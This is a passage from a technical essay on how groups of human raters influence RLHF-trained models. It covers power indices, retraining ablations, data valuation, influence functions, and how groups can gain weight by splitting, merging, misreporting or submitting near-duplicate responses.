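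Information about alliances can also produce odd results. Petróczy describes indices by Aleskerov and colleagues that estimate which IMF members would form coalitions, partly from their regional ties. Under the 85% rule, these indices ranked the group of countries that includes the Netherlands as more powerful than the United States, even though the United States has a veto.

A developer who keeps the optimisation strength β low has less need to know which groups agree with each other. Suppose the weights apply to rewards, there are two responses, and B and C always agree. By the formula for the optimal policy, reversing A's preference changes the probability of a response by 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 10, 0.12 at β = 100 and almost nothing at β = 1,000.

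### Retraining with a group's feedback removed or reversed

Unlike someone designing a constitution, a developer can test a group's influence directly by retraining the model with that group's feedback either removed or reversed. These two tests can give very different results.

Suppose the weights apply to the data and β = 1, so the probability of a response equals the combined weight of the groups that favour it. A and B favour the first response and C favours the second, so the model gives the first response 98% of the time. If the developer removes A and rescales the other weights, the figure is still 96%, because B also favours that response. If the developer instead reverses A's feedback, the figure falls to 49%.

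Removing A's data therefore shows how much the model depends on having it. Reversing A's judgments shows how the model responds when A wants something else, which is closer to what influence means here. But reversing all of them can create feedback that no real group would give, such as a preference for garbled answers. Reversing a group's judgments on one disputed topic, or substituting another group's judgments, is more realistic. Ali and colleagues' comparison of models trained on men's and women's ratings is a substitution test, though each model's ratings all came from one group.

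### A simulation that measures satisfaction

A reward model's accuracy in predicting each group's choices is easier to measure, but it doesn't show how much influence each group has. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports a simulation with three groups of 20 artificial raters. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred technical answers of 40 to 60 words, and the third preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

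A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted 56.2% of one group's choices and 41.2% and 40.3% of the other two groups' choices. The paper's alternative, PA-RLHF, sorts the feedback into three clusters by apparent taste and trains a separate reward model on each. This raised accuracy to 63.5% for the first group and to 68.8% and 73.1% for the other two.

The paper calls the best-predicted group the majority and attributes the gap to majority dominance. But every group had 20 raters, and each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, so the groups were about equally large. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the test used a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 11 points. The pooled model's overall accuracy was only 46.9%, worse than guessing. At most, the study, which did not train a language model,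 suggests that pooled training can serve equally large groups unequally.

The accuracy figures also don't show which group moved the reward model. Suppose a model's answers settle at the average of the three groups' preferred lengths, taking the middle of each range (27.5, 50 and 75 words). The model writes about 51 words, which suits the technical group very well, but it would write about 51 words even without that group's feedback. If the technical group then wanted 80 words instead of 50, the average would rise by ten words, the same as if either of the other groups raised its target by 30. The technical group therefore has no more influence than the others, even though it is the most satisfied.

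### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

Removing one group from the full set can miss its contribution when another group supplies similar feedback. Two methods of data valuation deal with this by considering every possible set of groups. Let U(S) be some measurement of a model trained only on the feedback of the groups in S. If there are n groups and S contains s of them, group i's values are

Data Shapley: Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [U(S with i) − U(S)]

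Data Banzhaf: (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)],

where both sums run over all sets S of the other groups. If U is 1 for sets that reach a quota and 0 for the rest, these are the Shapley–Shubik index and the Banzhaf measure.

Researchers usually let U be the model's accuracy, so the result shows how useful the data are. To measure influence, U should describe behaviour, such as how often the model recommends seeing a doctor. *Data Shapley* (2019) allows a data source to be a set of examples, so one source can be a whole group's feedback. This keeps n small, but the number of sets of groups doubles with each new group. Three groups require eight models (including one without any feedback), ten require 1,024, and 20 require over a million. With many groups, the developer has to estimate the values from a sample of these sets.

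The values can also differ greatly from a group's influence on the model the developer trains. Suppose A and C now favour a response, B opposes it, and the weights again apply to the data at β = 1. If the untrained model gives the response half the time, C's Data Shapley value is 0.18 and its Data Banzhaf value is 0.14. But when all three groups take part, reversing C's feedback changes the probability by only 0.02. The values are higher because they include a model trained on C's feedback alone, which always gives C's answer. They may be useful for deciding what to pay C for its data, but they overstate its influence on the shared model.

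Randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, is another difficulty. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) calculated the values of 20 images in an image-recognition dataset five times, changing only the random seeds. The rankings of the images were almost unrelated from run to run. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 if every run ranked the images in the same order, was 0.001 for the simple method of removing one image at a time and 0.038 for Data Shapley.

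Wang and Jia prove that Data Banzhaf is the most robust of a broad class of measures that includes the other two. It tolerates the largest worst-case errors in U before two clearly different items can swap ranks. Because it counts all sets equally, a group's value is the average of U over sets that include the group minus the average over sets that don't. This makes efficient use of each trained model, since every model helps to measure every group.

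A whole group's feedback should have a clearer effect than one image does, but a small group's effect is still hard to measure. Suppose a new random seed typically changes the share of a certain answer by two percentage points, and reversing C's feedback also changes it by two points. The developer needs about eight runs with C's real feedback and eight with it reversed for the difference to be twice its standard error. To detect a one-point effect as clearly, the developer needs 32 runs of each kind.

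### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating what would happen if one comparison counted slightly more. For a comparison d and a measurement f of the trained model, the formula is

I(d) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the loss on that comparison changes with the model's parameters, H describes the curvature of the average loss, and ∇f describes how the measurement changes with the parameters. A positive result means more weight on d would increase f. Summing the results over all of a group's comparisons estimates the effect of slightly increasing the group's weight.

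A language model's curvature matrix is far too large to compute exactly. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used an approximation and compressed the data stored for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, this preparation took 11.1 hours, and calculating all the influences then took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

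They tested the method on reward models with eight billion parameters. In one test, they changed 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses, then looked for comparisons that increased the model's loss on a set of concise, helpful answers. Given one altered and one unaltered comparison, the method scored the altered one higher about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For labels altered to favour flattery, the figure was 71%. In the original data, people judged that 47 of the 100 comparisons the method flagged most strongly had the wrong label, compared with 13 in a random 100.

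Another experiment simulated two labellers who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The expert labelled 432 pairs of responses and the non-expert labelled 8,218. The researchers trained a reward model on the non-expert's labels, identified the labels that pulled it away from the expert's judgments, and adjusted the non-expert's weights to be closer to the expert's. Agreement between the two labellers rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy on the expert's pairs rose by only 2.2%. The method could also show which of one group's judgments move a model away from another group's. But the researchers trained only on the non-expert's labels, so the experiment doesn't compare two groups' influence on a shared model.

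The formula behind these estimates assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. Min and colleagues also could not compare their estimates with exact values for models this large. They measured effects on the reward model, and a high β can greatly enlarge or hide these effects in the policy.

Changing a group's weight slightly can also have a very different effect from reversing its preference. Suppose the weights apply to rewards, β = 100, A and B favour the first response, and C favours the second. The model almost always gives the first response, and a slight change in A's weight makes almost no difference. But if A reverses its preference, the probability of the first response falls to 12%. Influence functions are therefore better suited to finding the groups and topics worth testing, and the developer should confirm any important result by retraining.

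## What happens when groups split, merge or misreport

Retraining shows how a model responds to a group's feedback, but the group may have chosen that feedback to get the response it wants. It may even have chosen its own boundaries. Suppose four groups each have a quarter of the people, and one splits into two equal halves that still want the same things:

| Weighting rule | Group's weight before | Halves' combined weight after |
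|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 25% | 25% |
| Square root of population | 25% | 32% |
| Equal weight per group | 25% | 40% |

A group that splits in two gains no weight under population weighting, because the halves' populations add up to the original one. Under equal weighting, each half counts as much as any other group, so together they have twice the weight of any other group. If there were 20 groups before the split, the halves' combined share of the total would be 9.5%, up from the original group's 5%.

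APPA, the adaptive method by Srewa and colleagues, has the same weakness as equal weights, because it gives each group a weight based only on its past score. If all the groups are equally satisfied, a group that splits in two raises its combined weight from 25% to 40%. Under the minimum rule, adding an exact copy of a group has no effect, since a second identical score can't change the lowest one. But a group could still gain by splitting off its least satisfied members, whose scores would then set the reward.

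The developer often decides where one group ends and another begins. A survey dataset may treat Protestants as one group or list Baptists, Methodists and Lutherans separately. If every group has equal weight, listing them separately could nearly triple Protestants' combined weight.

### Splitting a block of votes

A voter's share of voting power can rise or fall when the voter splits. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, study voters who divide their weight between several identities, which is hard to detect online. Take three voters with a weight of 2 each, one of whom splits into two voters with a weight of 1:

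| Quota | Share of power before | Halves' Banzhaf share | Halves' Shapley–Shubik share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% | 50% |

At a quota of 6, a proposal needs everybody's support before and after the split, so the voter that splits goes from one of three equally powerful voters to two of four. At a quota of 5, a proposal also needs all three voters before the split, but afterwards it can pass without one of the halves. The other two voters are still indispensable, so their shares of power grow.

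Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these effects. In a game that starts with n voters, splitting one voter in two multiplies its Shapley–Shubik share by at least 2/(n + 1) and at most 2n/(n + 1). Some games reach each limit. With nine voters, the share could fall to a fifth of its former size or rise by 80%. The Banzhaf share can at most double and can't fall below 1/n of its former size.

A voter can lose much of its power by splitting. Suppose one voter has a weight of 200, 99 others have a weight of 1 each, and the quota is 150. The large voter decides every outcome, so it has 100% of the power. If it splits into two voters of weight 100 who vote independently, their combined Banzhaf share is only about 20%.

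These are changes in shares of power. A step in Aziz and colleagues' proof implies that the halves' chances of being pivotal always add up to the original voter's chance. At a quota of 6, the original voter was pivotal one time in four, and each half is pivotal one time in eight. The halves' share rises only because the other voters' chances fall from one in four to one in eight.

If a group splits in two and the halves keep voting together, the split doesn't change any decision. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) make this point in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, but add that splitting can still matter when power determines what voters can get in return for their support. A consortium that divides its model's revenue by a power index would be vulnerable to such splits. So would a developer who sets weights assuming the halves vote independently, as Nassau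 County did with Hempstead's two supervisors.

### How hard is a profitable split to find?

Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices, so no known method is fast in every case. Aziz and colleagues prove this with games in which a very light voter is pivotal only if the heavier voters can be divided into two groups of equal total weight. Deciding whether the light voter should split then requires solving that division problem, which is also NP-hard.

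This offers little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 voters and tried every way of splitting one voter's weight into two whole numbers. At least one split increased the voter's total power in over 95.5% of games under the Shapley–Shubik index and over 92.5% under the Banzhaf index. Most splits reduced it, however, so a voter who split without doing the calculation would probably lose power. The calculation also requires knowing the quota and everyone else's weight.

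Splitting into more parts can turn a gain in influence into a loss. If two voters have a weight of 5 each and the quota is 6, a voter that splits in two raises its combined Shapley–Shubik share from 50% to 67%, but one that splits into five voters of weight 1 lowers it to 17%.

Gafni and colleagues prove a more general limit. The combined Shapley–Shubik share of all voters with a weight above 1 is never more than twice their share of the weight, however they split. The Banzhaf index has no such limit, so the Shapley–Shubik index is safer for dividing money among participants who can create identities freely.

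### Merging

Equal weights discourage groups from merging. If two of four groups merged, their combined weight would fall from 50% to 33%. Voting by blocs can encourage merging. If A, B and C have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and a label needs a total weight of 51 to be chosen, B and C can raise their combined share of power from 67% to 100% by agreeing to vote as one.

C should be wary of this deal. If the bloc settled its position by weight, B's 49 votes would always outweigh C's two, and C's chance of deciding a label would fall from one half to zero.

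A voter can even lose Banzhaf share by absorbing another voter. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, the weights are 6, 5 and five 1s, and the quota is 11. The largest voter's share drops from 47.8% to 47.2% when it takes over one of the smallest. This can't happen with the Shapley–Shubik index.

### Exaggeration

A group can also gain influence by misreporting what it wants. Suppose a developer sets a model's caution level, from 0 to 10, by taking a weighted average of the levels two groups report. One group has a weight of 0.6 and wants 4, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and wants 7.

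| First group reports | Second group reports | Caution level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 7 (honest) | 5.2 |
| 4 (honest) | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

The second group gains by exaggerating until the first group exaggerates too. In the last row, the first group gets exactly what it wants, and the second can't report anything higher. The result would be the same if the second group had wanted 5 or 9, so the model no longer reflects how much caution that group wants.

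Weighted rewards have the same problem, because a group that doubles all its scores doubles its effective weight. Standardising the scores prevents this, but a group can still lie about the order of responses. Kim and colleagues give an example with three responses:

- 30% of people rank them X, Y, Z.
- 45% rank them Y, X, Z.
- 25% rank them Z, X, Y.

The average Borda scores are 1.3 for X, 1.2 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so a model that maximises reward always gives X. If the 45% group falsely ranks X last, the score for X falls to 0.85 and the model always gives Y, the group's favourite. The group achieves this without exaggerating any score.

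Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider misreporting a major problem for today's chatbots, but they expect it to become more important as models make more consequential decisions.

### Removing the reason to misreport

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defines a weaker version that allows a limited gain. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, the paper shows that people can manipulate standard RLHF and proposes a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof.

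Wojtowicz and colleagues explain strategyproofness in terms of menus. The other participants' reports determine a participant's menu, which is the set of results that participant can bring about. Under a strategyproof rule, a participant who reports honestly always gets their favourite result from this menu.

The weighted median works this way. In the earlier example, A, B and C had weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and wanted caution levels of 2, 8 and 3. Whatever B reports, the median lies between 2 and 3, and an honest report already gives B the best available result, 3. With a weighted mean, B can move the result anywhere from 1.04 to 5.94. An honest report of 8 gives 4.96, but reporting 10 gives 5.94, which is closer to what B wants.

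The drawback is that the median ignores how far away the other groups' wishes are, so it would still be 3 if B wanted 4 instead of 8.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for models that choose between two options on many questions. Each group votes on each question, and a rule turns the votes into a probability for each option. Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an option never lowers its probability and an option that everyone votes for always wins. A group gains nothing by overstating how much it cares, because the rule counts only which side the group votes for. Switching sides doesn't help either, because the vote affects only that question and switching can't make the group's preferred option more likely.

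Both weighted majority voting and random dictatorship (following one participant chosen at random) meet these conditions. The developer can therefore remove the incentive to lie and still choose how much influence a minority should have.

When groups vote on each question separately, they lose the chance to trade. Suppose groups with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 disagree on two questions. The first group gains 10 points if it wins question one and loses 10 if it doesn't, but gains or loses only 1 point on question two. For the second group, the stakes are reversed.

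| Rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 11 | −11 |
| Random dictatorship, on average | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Each group wins its important question | 9 | 9 |

Under random dictatorship, both groups would be better off with the trade. To make it, each could vote against its own preference on the question it cares less about. Strategyproofness rules out a group gaining by misreporting on its own, but not groups gaining through agreements like this one.

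The result also assumes that a group's benefit from one answer doesn't depend on the others. If a group accepts short answers only when the model cites its sources, its best vote on length may depend on how the vote on sources will go.

### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues' proportional algorithm allows some gain from misreporting but limits it by the group's size. If a share w of people have the same first choice, no false ranking by them can raise that response's probability above

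(w + 1)/2.

A group with 30% of the people can therefore never get more than 65% of the responses. In the example with X, Y and Z, honest rankings give Y a probability of 36%. If the 45% group falsely ranks X last, Y rises to 45%, the group's share of the population, whereas the same false ranking under RLHF raised Y to 100%.

The general limit is weak for small groups, since a group with 2% of the people could in principle get 51%. Kim and colleagues also give a tighter limit,

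u/(u + 1 − w),

where u is the response's worst head-to-head result. If half of people prefer the small group's favourite to its strongest rival, the limit is 34%. If only the group itself does, the limit is 2%.

In the film-ranking experiment, one group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under the proportional algorithm with s = 1.

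The algorithm is not guaranteed to choose the response that beats all others in majority votes. The limit also covers only the probability of a group's first choice, so a group that cares about avoiding its least favourite response may have other reasons to lie.

### Reporting low satisfaction

Under adaptive weights, a group can deliberately mark harshly to raise its nominal weight. If two groups in APPA are equally satisfied, with average scores of 0.8, the server uses a plain average. But if one of them lowers all its scores by 0.2, the fairness index falls to about 0.98. This switches on the adaptive weights, and that group's nominal weight rises toward 88%. About half of the drop in its scores registers within three batches.

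A larger lie gains the group even more influence. If the group divides all its scores by ten, the differences between them also shrink tenfold, which by itself would reduce its influence on training. But its average score falls to 0.08, and its weight relative to the other group's eventually grows by a factor of about 1,300. Overall, its effective weight relative to the other group's rises more than a hundredfold.

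If both groups do this, neither gains an advantage, and the scores no longer show which group needs help. APPA's tests calculate every group's rewards with a common formula, but this doesn't fully prevent misreporting, because the formula relies on examples from each group's private data, which the server never sees. A group could supply examples that make its opinions look more extreme. This would make the model appear to serve that group badly and would also shift the target the model is trained to match.

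The developer could limit the damage by capping each group's weight at, say, twice its population share. But the cap would also limit help for small groups that really are badly served.

### Near-duplicate responses

The result can change even if every group is honest and keeps its weight. Suppose people compare three answers to a question about back pain:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
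|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Exercise | Rest | See a doctor |
| 15% | Rest | See a doctor | Exercise |
| 25% | See a doctor | Rest | Exercise |

"Exercise" wins 60% of its comparisons and "rest" wins 57.5%, so the reward model ranks "exercise" first. Now the developer adds a paraphrase of "see a doctor", and people have no overall preference between the two versions. "Exercise" still wins 60% of its comparisons, but "rest" rises to 63.3%, because it does well against "see a doctor" and is now compared with two versions of it. The reward model therefore ranks "rest" first, although 60% of people still prefer "exercise" to "rest".

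A group that supplies responses for comparison could exploit this. Supporters of "rest" could submit many versions of "see a doctor", the answer that "rest" beats most easily, and still judge every pair honestly. The same effect can arise by accident because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the number of versions of an answer often depends on how the developer samples and filters responses.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning has this weakness and proposes a correction. The method represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by how much of the space is closer to it than to any other response, so near-duplicates share a weight. In the back-pain example, if the two versions of "see a doctor" share the original's weight equally, "rest" returns to 57.5% and "exercise" is first again. In the paper's test on one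 prompt, with language models writing and judging the answers, adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the corrected ones.

Nash learning would choose "exercise" with or without the paraphrase, because a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. Halpern and colleagues note that when no answer wins every such comparison, exact copies still make no difference to Nash learning, but near-copies can, however similar they are.

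Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people value two responses almost equally when the similarity measure places them close together. This is reasonable if the responses differ only by a synonym, but it fails if the measure places "take two tablets" close to "take twelve tablets". The correction would then treat a dangerous answer as a near-duplicate of a safe one.
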